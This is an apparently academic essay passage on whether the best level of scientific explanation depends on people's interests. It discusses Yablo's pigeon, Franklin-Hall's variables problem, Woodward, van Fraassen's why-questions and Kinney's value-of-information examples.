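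Cohesion also causes trouble for Fodor's examples. Handing over shells and signing a cheque are physically about as unlike as a rock and a bomb. If cohesion requires physical likeness, the procedure stops long before it reaches "she paid". It gets there if economic likeness is enough, but only because someone has already decided that economic kinds count. Strevens's other commitments suggest physical likeness, since he holds that all explanation rests on causal influence at the fundamental level. He also holds that a generalisation whose instances are physically very diverse leaves an explanation incomplete until someone shows why it holds for all of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes make the same point. That seems correct, and it counts in the reductionist's favour.

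### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, on his view it does so because the target is red, not because it is scarlet, since any other shade of red would also have made it peck.

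Yablo's definition, as Woodward gives it, compares a property with more general and more specific ones. A property C is proportional to an effect E if two things hold:

- For any more general property that C falls under, if that property had been present without C, E would not have happened.
- For any more specific version of C, if C had been present without that version, E would still have happened.

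Red passes both tests. A target that was coloured but not red would not have drawn a peck, and one that was red but not scarlet would have. Scarlet fails because red, which is more general, was enough to draw a peck.

Woodward adapted the idea in 2010 to causes and effects that are variables, which can each take at least two values. He says an explanation should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and nothing else, so that every change in the cause changes the effect. Franklin-Hall takes this to require a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. "Red or not red" matches "peck or not peck", but "scarlet or not scarlet" doesn't, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target, which isn't scarlet.

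This looks like what defenders of autonomy need. The condition mentions nobody's purposes, and it prefers the coarser description.

### Too many variables

Franklin-Hall argues that the preference is an illusion that depends on which alternative to scarlet we choose. Woodward's theory doesn't require the alternative to be "not scarlet", so we can choose a variable whose two values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values match the outcomes one-to-one, and "scarlet rather than cyan" passes the test as well as "red rather than not red" does.

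She shows that the trick always works, and not only for colours. The actual cause can be as precise as we like, and the alternative need only be one other precise state in which the effect would not have occurred. If a pigeon pecks when someone puts a weight of 20 grams or more on its back, and the actual weight was 30 grams, then "30 grams rather than 10" and "at least 20 grams rather than less" both pass.

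A natural objection is that the scarlet-cyan variable leaves out all the other colours. Franklin-Hall therefore considers adding a requirement of exhaustivity, that the cause variable cover every way in which the effect or its absence might come about. This favours red over scarlet. But suppose that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated part of its brain. Then the variable that covers the most possibilities has the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or brain stimulation" and "none of these". This variable also matches pecking one-to-one, so it does better than red by these requirements.

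When foxes have multiplied and rabbits have become scarce, an ecologist explains the scarcity by citing the foxes. By the new standard, she should instead cite the fact that there was either a fox boom, a flood, a hunting season, an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows. No scientist explains things like this. Franklin-Hall says such accounts suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they are pitched at so high a level that they hardly specify what happened.

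A third requirement, stability, seems to favor a less general explanation. A causal relationship is more stable if fewer background conditions have to stay in place for it to hold. For a red target to cause pecking, there must be light and the nerves from the pigeon's eyes must be intact. For food to cause pecking, there may need to be moving air to carry its smell. The long "or" variable depends on the conditions for every cause on the list, so it is less stable than red alone. Perhaps the best explanation is the one that best balances coverage against stability.

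But we can also build the background conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "a red target with light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, or..." until it includes every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. Its second value is everything else. This leaves no background conditions to disturb and nothing to trade off.

| Values of the cause variable | One-to-one with pecking? | Possibilities left out | Background conditions needed |
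|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet / cyan | Yes | Other colours, and causes other than colour | Those for seeing the target |
| Red / not red | Yes | Causes other than colour | Those for seeing the target |
| Red, food, tickling or brain stimulation / none of these | Yes | None | Those for every cause listed |
| Every complete set of circumstances that leads to pecking / all others | Yes | None | None |

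The last variable does best on every requirement, yet "the pigeon pecked because it was in one of the situations in which it pecks" explains next to nothing. Franklin-Hall calls this the variables problem. Woodward's theory allows any variable with at least two values, so a philosopher who wants to recommend the explanation that cites "red" needs a further restriction on variables.

She considers two possible restrictions and is wary of both. A metaphysical restriction would admit only natural properties, but if we identify these by looking at the terms scientists use, we do little more than report scientists' habits. A pragmatic restriction, which she attributes to John Campbell, would favour variables that people can currently manipulate. This would favour psychological explanations, because we can change what someone does more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons.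 But the right level would then change with every new instrument, and it is unclear what the restriction would imply for astrophysics, where nobody can manipulate the objects being studied.

### Separate causes and alternative values

Blanchard thinks the overshoot comes from requiring an explanation to cover separate causes as well as alternatives to the cause it cites. Cyan and crimson are alternatives to scarlet, since a target cannot be two of these colours all over at once. Tickling is not an alternative to a red target, because someone could tickle the pigeon while it looked at one. Blanchard's version of exhaustivity requires only that an explanation cover the alternatives.

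He has a good reason for the distinction. Anyone who knows that the pigeon pecked because the target was red rather than not red can work out that a cyan target would have prevented it. Moving from scarlet to red therefore loses no information about how the pecking could have been prevented. Moving from red to the long list does lose such information, because the list is also consistent with someone tickling the pigeon, in which case changing the target would have made no difference. In fact, changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking.

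That explains why the list isn't better than red. Blanchard adds a principle, specificity, to explain why it is worse. Other things being equal, an explanation should not cite as possible causes things that could have been changed without affecting the outcome. Nobody was tickling the pigeon, so preventing tickling would have changed nothing. The same reasoning seems to count against the variable in the last row of the table, because someone who knows only that some sufficient set of circumstances held cannot tell what to change.

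Blanchard answers the objection about long lists without appealing to anyone's particular purposes. The answer relies on facts about which states exclude one another and on the general aim of finding out how the event could have been prevented. But it does not deal with every fine-grained rival. One such rival uses a variable with a separate value for every shade and a rule that assigns "peck" to each shade of red and "no peck" to each of the others. This covers all the colours and makes no mistakes. To rank it below red, Blanchard relies on the part of Woodward's 2010 condition that rules out distinctions without a difference, and Woodward has since given that part up.

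### Woodward's later answer

Woodward gave it up because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both result in Y = 6. A strict one-to-one condition would count this against an explanation of Y in terms of X, though nothing is wrong with that explanation. He now holds that, among true causal claims about a fixed effect, we should prefer those that more fully show what the effect depends on. By this standard, "red rather than not red" is better than "scarlet rather than cyan", but only as good as the full table of shades.

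He answers the long list by representing colour, tickling and brain stimulation as three variables, each with its own arrow to pecking. Blindfolding the pigeon cuts only the first arrow, which a diagram with one merged variable cannot represent. Franklin-Hall had already considered a network of separate causes and argued that it would not favour the higher level. A network with scarlet as the actual cause can cover as much as one with red. Once we compare networks, the best one will also include the workings of the pigeon's brain, for the same reason that an account of a car's engine lets us answer more questions than an account of its pedal.

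Woodward replies by asking when higher-level explanations are no worse than lower-level ones, rather than trying to show that they are better. His answer is that they are no worse when the detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant to the effect, given the coarse ones. This means that each variable makes a difference to the effect on its own, but once we fix the coarse variable, changing the detailed one makes no further difference. For example, the shade of the target affects whether the pigeon pecks, but given that the target is red, it makes no difference which shade of red it is.

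In the simplest case, the detailed state s determines both the coarse variable, f(s), and the effect, h(s). The detail is irrelevant given the coarse variable if any two states with the same coarse value have the same effect, that is, if f(s) = f(t) always implies h(s) = h(t). This is more demanding than multiple realisation, which requires only that some different detailed states share a coarse value.

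Real cases often fall slightly short of this test. Given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost all further detail about its molecules is irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour, but in rare arrangements that detail matters. Woodward accepts near-irrelevance as enough. He also expects many higher-level explanations to fail the test. He thinks facts about neurons probably still matter to much of human behaviour once the psychological facts are fixed. If so, an explanation that combines the two will be better than a purely psychological one.

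Experimenters can test whether the detail is irrelevant, given a particular coarse variable and effect, and the answer doesn't depend on what they want. But the condition does not by itself select a level. Suppose the only possible targets are scarlet, crimson, cyan and green. There are fifteen ways to group them. If the effect is whether the pigeon pecks, the condition excludes every grouping that puts a red target with one that isn't red. That leaves four groupings, in which we pair the two reds, pair the other two, do both or do neither. "Red or not red" meets the condition, but so does the finest description, because it leaves no detail to vary.

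If we added a rule to choose the fewest groups, it would give a sensible answer only after someone had decided that colour is the variable to sort. For these four targets, the rule selects "red or not red". But if s describes the pigeon's whole situation, not just the colour, the fewest groups are "the situations in which it pecks" and "all the others", which is Franklin-Hall's useless variable again. Blanchard's distinction between alternatives and separate causes would exclude that variable, but the condition does not contain this distinction.

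Which groupings pass also depends on the effect being explained. Suppose the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson and we want to explain how hard it pecks. Only two of the fifteen groupings now pass, and "red or not red" isn't one of them. Woodward accepts that irrelevance is always relative to an effect and that investigators' interests help to decide which effect they study. In a similar example he gives from physics, certain variables make quantum details irrelevant to much of a gas's behaviour but not to its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by a degree. This dependence on interests doesn't undermine the autonomy view, since everyone agrees that the use we have for an explanation can determine which question we ask.

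A tie between the detailed explanation and the coarser one is a bigger problem for the autonomy view, because reductionists can accept it. They claim only that the detailed explanation is always at least as good. Woodward breaks the tie by comparing only explanations that people can actually produce. For him, a derivation that exists only in principle explains nothing until someone exhibits it. In the mid-1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Woodward's rule is sensible for working scientists, but the autonomy view is also supposed to hold for the being who can follow every ion, and the rule sets that being aside.

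Such a being could give two kinds of detailed answer. If it said only that the target was scarlet and that the pigeon pecked, it would leave out the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "Because it was red" would then be the better explanation for anyone who asked why the pigeon pecked rather than not. If it added a complete table of which shades lead to pecking, it would leave out nothing, but its answer would match the coarse explanation because the table includes the same division of shades into red and not red.

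## The view that an explanation is good only for a question and a purpose

Reductionists and defenders of the autonomy view disagree about which explanation of the withdrawal would be best for a being who can follow every ion. Bas van Fraassen thinks the being may have no explanation at all. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that if an omniscient being had no particular interests, and never thought of Caesar's death as a stabbing or as an assassination, no why-question would ever arise for it. It would have all the information needed to answer such questions, but he denies that this information is an explanation by itself. Information is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else. If the being did have interests, its questions would depend on context as much as ours do.

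### The parts of a why-question

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things together make up a why-question, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the topic, which is the explanandum.
- X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner is asking for.

An answer has the form "P rather than the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. This counts as an answer to Q only if A stands in the relation R to P and X. Van Fraassen thinks "because" indicates only that A is a reason of the requested kind, whereas many philosophers expect it to add something deeper, such as a necessary connection in nature.

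The relevance relation can change while the topic and the contrast class stay the same. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it is the right answer if the two are rewiring the house and the father is afraid that he has caused a short circuit.

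The theory can account for levels of explanation through R. An economist, a psychologist and a neuroscientist might all ask why the depositor withdrew her savings rather than leaving them in the bank. If each wants a different kind of reason, they are asking three questions, and their answers do not compete.

Van Fraassen thinks some questions should be rejected rather than answered. For him, a question arises in a context only if the background knowledge there implies that P is true and the other members of X are false, and does not rule out every possible answer. His example is a mayor with paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and few of them. If the mayor's mother asks why he has it and her other sons do not, the answer is that he had syphilis. If every member of his country club had untreated syphilis and someone asks why only he developed paresis, van Fraassen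 thinks there is no answer. The question could still arise for a doctor who suspected an undiscovered factor, because her background knowledge would not rule out an answer.

In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), Salmon doubts that every explanation answers a why-question. After a DC-9 flipped onto its back while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm, he wondered how that could have happened. News reports suggested turbulence from another aircraft's wing tips, or ice on only one wing. Salmon counts both as satisfactory answers to his question, although he did not yet know why the plane had flipped. His point corrects the theory, but it fits the idea that an answer's merit depends on the question.

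### Scoring the answers

Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones. He proposes judging an answer by how probable it is given the background knowledge, how far it favours the fact to be explained over its alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers.

An answer can favour P without making P probable, or even raising its probability. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand alternatives, E₁ to E₁₀₀₀. At first, the first ten each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Given A, the probability of E₁ falls to 0.09, and each of the other 999 has a probability of about 0.001. A favours E₁ because E₁ was only as likely as nine of the alternatives before, and is now almost a hundred times as likely as any other.

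One answer can also make another irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that are harder to get into. "Because she is a woman" seems to explain why Janet was not admitted, until we learn that she applied to history, which admits men and women at the same rate. Her sex makes no difference to her chances there, so "because she applied to history" is the better answer. Philosophers say that it "screens off" the first.

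This resembles Woodward's test, in which a detailed variable is irrelevant if it makes no further difference once we fix a coarse one. But van Fraassen applies his test only to answers of the kind requested. If someone wants to know the mechanical cause of a death, "a heavy blow on the head" is not a worse answer just because another kind of information screens it off. So even if the depositor's fear screened off the details of her neurons, a neuroscientist who asked about neural events would have no reason to prefer an answer that cited the fear.

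The score also depends on which background knowledge we use. Anyone who asks why the depositor withdrew her savings already knows that she did, so for them the withdrawal has a probability of 1 with or without the answer. To measure favouring, we have to set that knowledge aside and keep only some of the rest. Van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to choose what to keep, and he treats this choice as also depending on context. The choice can change the score. If we keep the knowledge that a rumour was going round, "Because her balance was above the insurance limit" favours withdrawal strongly. If we drop it, the same answer may hardly favour withdrawal at all, since people with large balances mostly leave them alone on an ordinary Friday.

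### The tower and its shadow

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long when the sun is about 53 degrees above the horizon. Anyone who knows the sun's angle α can use l = h/tan α to deduce the shadow's length l from the pole's height h, or the height from the shadow. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow, but not the other way around. This was a problem for Hempel, because both deductions use the same laws and meet his conditions for explanation equally well. Van Fraassen thinks the asymmetry comes from the kind of reason people usually want, and that a change of context should therefore sometimes reverse it.

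He supports this with a story. A guest is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards them, and the guest asks why the shadow has to be so long. The Chevalier says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made it 175 feet high, and the length of the shadow follows from that height, the position of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. Late that evening, a housemaid gives the guest another account. She says the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved, and that it had to be so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset.

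In her account, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. Kitcher objects in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) that the shadow helps only because it gives the guest information about the builder's plans. A full explanation of the height would include those plans, the builder's success in carrying them out, and the stability of the result. The story gives no context in which the shadow, the sun's angle and the laws of optics explain the height by themselves.

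Kitcher seems to be right. If the Chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow had stopped short of the terrace, his wish would have explained the tower's height just as well. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen but concedes that he reinterpreted the problem rather than solving it as it arose for Hempel. The asymmetry can also be explained without appeal to anyone's interests, since making the tower taller lengthens the shadow, but the tower does not grow when the sinking sun lengthens the shadow.

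### Explanatory power and truth

Van Fraassen also denies that a theory's explanatory power is further evidence of its truth, beyond its fit with what we observe. He thinks that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, which means roughly that what it implies about observable things is true. Many realists reply that our best theories also explain what we observe, and that this gives us an extra reason to believe what they imply about unobservable things, such as electrons. Van Fraassen thinks explanatory power goes beyond empirical adequacy only in ways that reflect our concerns. On his view, a theory that answers more of the questions we care about is more useful to us, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

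Van Fraassen supports his view with examples from the history of science. Newton explained the tides, although his theory turned out to be false, and he declined to give any cause of gravity. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations between particles that have interacted and then separated, but gives no causal mechanism for these correlations. Physicists have tested rival theories that make different predictions, but van Fraassen says nobody insists on adding a mechanism that would change no predictions. He overstates how little such additions matter to physicists, since David Bohm had published a theory of roughly this kind in 1952 and it still has defenders.

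Looking for explanations has been very successful, for instance when physicists looked for the atomic structure behind the spectra of the elements. This may seem odd if explanatory power is no sign of truth. Van Fraassen answers that a good explanation needs an acceptable theory, so people who look for explanations are mostly looking for theories that are simpler, more unified and more likely to be empirically adequate.

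Salmon thinks that to explain something is to expose the hidden mechanisms that produce it. In 1976, many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at nearly the same time, and nobody could explain this satisfactorily until researchers identified the *Legionella* bacillus and located its source. For Salmon, an explanation like this gives us knowledge of the world beyond what we can observe.

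People can accept the theory of why-questions and still side with Salmon about this. Cani illustrates this with Ernest Rutherford's explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles. It succeeded partly because physicists of the time expected an answer in terms of the microscopic structure of matter. That expectation was part of the context, but people can still believe that atoms really have nuclei.

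### The Eiffel Tower and the depositor

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that pragmatics alone cannot solve the traditional problems of explanation. Their best-known objection is that if nothing limits R, any truth can explain any other. Kitcher later set out the construction behind this objection. Let A be "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and B be "the depositor withdrew her savings".

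1. Take B as the topic, and let the contrast class contain B and its denial: X = {B, not-B}.
2. Let R hold between A and the pair ⟨B, X⟩, and between nothing else: R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}.
3. We know that B is true, and nothing we know rules out a true answer, so the question ⟨B, X, R⟩ arises.
4. A is true and stands in the relation R to ⟨B, X⟩, so the only direct answer is "She withdrew her savings because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

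Van Fraassen could reply that this is an answer but a bad one, because the location of the Eiffel Tower does not favour her withdrawing the money over leaving it. But we can easily build an answer that passes his tests by replacing A with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and either it is not in Paris or she withdrew her savings". We know that this is true. It implies B, so it favours B as strongly as any answer could. And since R admits no other answer, it has no rivals.

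*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) describes another, less artificial example from Kitcher and Salmon. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon think people who accept twentieth-century science should reject the question.

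Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen would reject it too, because he had already limited R. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and people select among them according to their interests. The stars are not a relevant factor in Kennedy's death, nor is the Eiffel Tower in the withdrawal. Cani quotes Alan Richardson, who made the same reply.

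The limit also applies to reasons for rejecting a question. Lloyd and Anderson imagine a study in which one subject develops lung cancer and the others do not. Bill asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history, and Jane answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is sure that smoking is irrelevant. He has no right to reject the question if he is relying on his tarot reader, but he may if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference.

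According to the abstract of *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon had argued that if van Fraassen adds limits to keep out silly explanations, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena. Lloyd and Anderson reply that realists can find out which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories. In practice, then, both sides will accept, reject and grade the same explanations.

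This deals with the Eiffel Tower, but it makes explanation relative to what a community accepts. Cani allows that the stars can explain a death where people accept astrology as knowledge. Realists would say that these people only think they have an explanation, which seems a better description. Someone who gives up astrology does not conclude that the stars once explained deaths but no longer do. We do still say that Newton explained the tides, but he was very nearly right about them.

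Limiting R to what science accepts doesn't settle the dispute about levels, either. Ions, neurons, fears and deposit contracts are all relevant to the withdrawal according to accepted science. On van Fraassen's theory, the choice among them still depends on the questioner's interests.

### Causal patterns and simplified brains

More recent pragmatists pay closer attention to how scientists choose what to study and what to leave out. Angela Potochnik holds that scientists in different fields pick out different causal patterns according to their interests. The depositor's Friday morning fits many such patterns. One connects insurance limits with queues at many banks, and another connects fear with haste in people who may never have had a bank account. Researchers choose among these patterns but do not invent them. This fits her argument that explanations at different levels offer different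 kinds of generality.

Potochnik (2021), in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, grants that the idea of levels helped philosophers state the case against reductionism, but she thinks it now misleads them by misrepresenting how explanations are related, making the candidate explanations seem fewer than they are, and obscuring how the choice between them varies from one research project to another. The depositor example illustrates the last two complaints. A psychologist who studies rumours and one who studies anxiety would cite different causes of the depositor's withdrawal, neither at a higher level than the other, so the phrase "the psychological explanation" wrongly suggests that there is only one.

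These are good objections to any theory on which each level supplies one explanation and we need only choose the level. They are weaker against Robertson and Wilson's looser notion, on which a level is a class of question-and-answer pairs and may contain many candidate explanations. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik also criticises two ways of rescuing levels of organisation. Some philosophers try to make the concept more precise, while others treat it as a rough guide with exceptions. She thinks both strategies have drawbacks, and that the difficulties get worse when different people pursue both at once.

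Mazviita Chirimuuta, who writes about neuroscience, holds that models of the brain simplify it for human purposes. Suppose an engineer wants to predict the movement of the depositor's hand from recordings of her motor neurons, perhaps to control an artificial limb. A model that reduces each neuron to its firing rate may be good enough. A pharmacologist who wants to block pain in the same arm needs a model that includes the ion channels. Both models leave out most of what the neurons do, but neither is wrong to do so. Robertson and Wilson report that Chirimuuta also warns against concluding that something has levels just because it is useful to model it at several levels.

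An opponent can accept all this and still deny that the ranking of answers to a single question depends on their use. The engineer wants to explain a movement, and the pharmacologist wants to explain how a signal travels along a nerve. They are explaining different things, so we would expect them to need different models.

### Interests choose the question and the world ranks the answers

Many philosophers take the moderate view that people's interests determine the question and the world determines which answer is best. In Salmon's version, as Lloyd and Anderson describe it, pragmatic factors determine which facts are salient to us but not which facts are relevant.

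Kitcher shows how to build such a view from van Fraassen's own ideas and Railton's ideal explanatory text. He starts with ideal questions, whose relevance relations a correct theory of explanation would allow. An ordinary question is genuine only if an answer to it would give people information about the answer to an ideal question. Context can then determine which part of the ideal text people want to hear about, but it cannot add irrelevant facts to the text, such as facts about the Eiffel Tower. Kitcher admits that the central task of saying which relevance relations are genuine remains to be done.

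*A framework for inter-level explanations* (2014) defends a position somewhat closer to pragmatism. It accepts that no general rule favours higher or lower levels, but denies that pragmatic factors alone determine the right one. How fine-grained an explanation should be depends on both people's purposes and a fact about the world, namely whether two explanations describe the same causal process or distinct ones. In the depositor's case, accounts of her fear and of the neurons involved plausibly describe one process, while an account of how the rumour started describes another.

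The table shows the main authors' positions on the three dependence claims, assuming that a question consists only of a topic and a contrast class.

| | Use selects the question | Use ranks the true answers | Use decides whether something explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | Yes | Yes | Yes, among factors that accepted science counts as relevant |
| Potochnik | Yes | Yes | Not by itself, because the causal pattern must be real |
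| Chirimuuta | Yes | Yes, for models of the brain | Not part of her claim about simplification |
| Kitcher and Salmon | Yes | No | No |

Van Fraassen's row changes if we count questions as he does. He makes the relevance relation R part of the question, so a father who wants to know about guests and a father who is worried about the wiring are asking different questions. Most of the role he gives to interests is then to determine which question is asked, which is uncontroversial. He also leaves the choice of background knowledge for scoring answers to context, but he does not show that this choice depends on anyone's purposes. On this reading, he is much less radical than his reputation suggests.

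However, putting R into the question makes the moderate view impossible to refute if every difference in purpose, such as the one between the minister and the doctor, counts as a difference in R. Its defenders therefore need to say in advance what R may contain. Kinds of cause, such as motives or neural events, seem fair to include, because a speaker could name them when asking the question. "Whatever would help me to decide whether to guarantee deposits" does not, because it puts the purpose itself into the question.

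Under that restriction, a pragmatist could refute the moderate view with an example of two people whose questions match in all three parts but who should prefer different answers because they face different decisions. Experiments can show whether people do rank explanations this way, but not whether they are right to.

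## Does the best amount of detail change with the decision?

In *Getting the details just right*, the philosopher David Kinney (2018) argues that people who face different decisions need different amounts of detail. On his account, an explanation has the right amount of detail for someone when it contains all the information they would pay for and none that they consider worthless. His example is a life-insurance agent, Smith, who is deciding whether to sell Jones a policy. If she turns away every smoker, she would pay to learn whether Jones smokes, but not how many cigarettes he has smoked. If she accepts some light smokers, she would pay for the number too. Kinney concludes that "Jones developed lung cancer because he is a smoker" is the better explanation for Smith in the first case, and that an explanation giving the number is better in the second.

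### What a detail is worth

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning it before they act. Suppose that a person will observe O, then choose an action a, and that u is the payoff. The value of the information is

VOI(O) = Σₒ p(o) · maxₐ E(u | a, o) − maxₐ E(u | a).

The first term is the expected payoff of someone who sees the observation o and then takes the best action given it. The second is the expected payoff of someone who must choose without seeing it. Kinney (2018), in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, uses this idea to measure how deep an explanation is for a given person making a given decision.

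Suppose patients have received 0, 10, 20 or 30 mg of a drug, all four doses are equally common, and the chances of recovery are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. A doctor has to decide whether to discharge a patient before she can tell if the patient has recovered. She gains 1 for discharging a recovered patient, loses 1 for discharging an unrecovered one, and gets 0 for keeping the patient in.

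If she knows nothing about the dose, the chance of recovery is 0.475, the average across the four doses. Discharging the patient would bring her 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05 on average, so she keeps the patient in and gets 0. If she learns the dose was low (0 or 10 mg), she still keeps the patient in. If she learns it was high (20 or 30 mg), the chance of recovery is 0.85, and discharging the patient brings her 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Half the patients had a high dose, so knowing "low or high" is worth 0.35 to her. Knowing the exact dose is worth no more, because she would discharge patients on 20 mg and 30 mg anyway.

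An insurer can either offer the same patient a policy or decline and get 0. If it offers the policy, it gains 1 if the patient has recovered and loses 7 otherwise, so it should offer only if the chance of recovery is above 7/8, or 0.875. A patient on a high dose has a chance of 0.85, so the insurer declines whether the dose was low or high, and the coarse description is worth nothing to it. But a patient on 30 mg has a chance of 0.9, so offering that patient the policy gains the insurer 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on average. A quarter of the patients had that dose, so knowing the exact dose is worth 0.05 per patient.

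The doctor and the insurer could both ask why patients recover rather than stay ill, and want an answer in terms of the dose. On Kinney's account, the doctor should prefer an answer that distinguishes only high doses from low ones, and the insurer should prefer one that singles out 30 mg.

### Measuring information without a decision

Other measures leave payoffs out. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In its causal form, it is

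I(C; E) = Σ q(c) · p(e | do(c)) · log₂[p(e | do(c)) / p(e)],

where the sum runs over all values c of the cause and e of the effect, do(c) means that an intervention sets the cause to c, and q(c) is the probability of that intervention. The table compares three descriptions of the dose.

| What someone learns | Worth to the doctor | Worth to the insurer | Mutual information with recovery, in bits |
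|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the dose was low or high | 0.35 | 0 | 0.459 |
| Whether the dose was 30 mg or less | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.192 |
| The exact dose | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.466 |

On this measure, more detail never scores lower, because anyone who knows the exact dose can work out whether it was high. The scores are equal only when the extra detail doesn't affect the chances, as with 0 and 10 mg. The chances differ between 20 and 30 mg, so "low or high" scores 0.007 bits lower than the exact dose.

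This small loss is a problem for defenders of the autonomy view who rely on proportionality. Yablo's pigeon always pecks at red, so "red or not red" carries as much information about its pecking as a full list of shades. But when a cause only changes the chances of an effect, a finer description usually carries slightly more information. Kinney therefore argues that a more proportional explanation is not always more abstract.

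Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, put a similar point to Woodward. People say that smoking causes lung cancer even if some brands are slightly more dangerous, and they seem right to, although Woodward's criterion favours mentioning the brand. Woodward replied that he mainly had in mind cases where the omitted detail makes almost no difference, such as describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. He granted that people often leave out information that does make a difference, either to make a claim that applies more widely or to save memory and effort. He doubted that there is one correct rate for trading information against these benefits, but he also doubted that saying people maximise their own utility explains much.

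However, the value of information alone gives no reason to prefer the coarser description either. The doctor could learn the exact dose and then act as if she knew only that it was high. So more detail is never worth less to anyone, if we ignore the money, time and effort it takes to get and use it. This is close to what reductionists claim about explanations. Kinney favours the coarser description only by adding that explanations should omit worthless information. That is good advice for people with limited time and memory, but it needs some other justification for a being who can follow every ion.

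When neither description is a coarser version of the other, the decision matters even if both are equally easy to remember. "Low or high" and "30 mg or less" each divide the doses into two groups, so neither is harder to remember. The doctor should prefer "low or high" and the insurer "30 mg or less", even though "30 mg or less" carries less than half as much information about recovery. *Natural Abstraction*, a forum post, discusses more generally when agents with different aims will prefer the same information. Such agents all rank the exact dose at least as high as any grouping of doses, but they need not agree about which grouping is best.

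### Grouping causes by payoff

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, turn a related idea into an algorithm. They start from an existing method, causal feature learning, which groups two values of a cause only if they give every effect the same probability. In their invented data, people who smoke Marlboro have a 2.6 per cent chance of dying before 50, and people who smoke other brands have a 2.4 per cent chance, so the method puts Marlboro in a separate group. It also groups effects that have the same probability as each other for every value of the cause. In these data, that is true of dying before 50 and living past 90, so the method treats them as a single outcome.

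Kinney and Watson use payoffs to avoid both results. For the person in their example, not smoking has an expected payoff of about 1,947, against about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. Their rule groups together all the options that are not best, so it combines the brands. It keeps early and late deaths apart because the person values them differently.

The same rule works badly on the drug. If a doctor were choosing the dose to maximize recoveries, 30 mg would be best, and the rule would group 20 mg with 10 mg and no drug. That grouping is harmless when she is choosing a dose, but if a patient on 20 mg recovers, "because the dose was below 30 mg" is a terrible explanation. Grouping options by their payoffs can therefore produce a bad variable, "every option that isn't best", which is about as uninformative as "every situation in which the pigeon pecks", the variable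 Franklin-Hall used against Woodward.

### Experiments on people's preferences

Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, tested whether people judge explanations differently depending on the task they expect to do. They described fictional objects and organisms to participants recruited online. One, the glenta, was a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day. Light-seeking receptors make it rise, and rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Participants rated explanations of this behaviour from 1 to 9. A mechanistic explanation cited the receptors, a teleological one cited the benefit, and a formal one said only that glentas do this. Everyone received the same facts, but some participants expected to make predictions about new items from their causes, others from their functions, and others from their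 categories.

In the first experiment, with 412 participants, mechanistic explanations scored 7.44 on average among people who expected to reason from causes and 6.64 among people who expected to reason from functions. Teleological explanations scored 6.57 and 7.49 in the same two groups. These effects were small compared with people's general preferences. Formal explanations, for example, averaged only about 4 even among people who expected to reason from categories.

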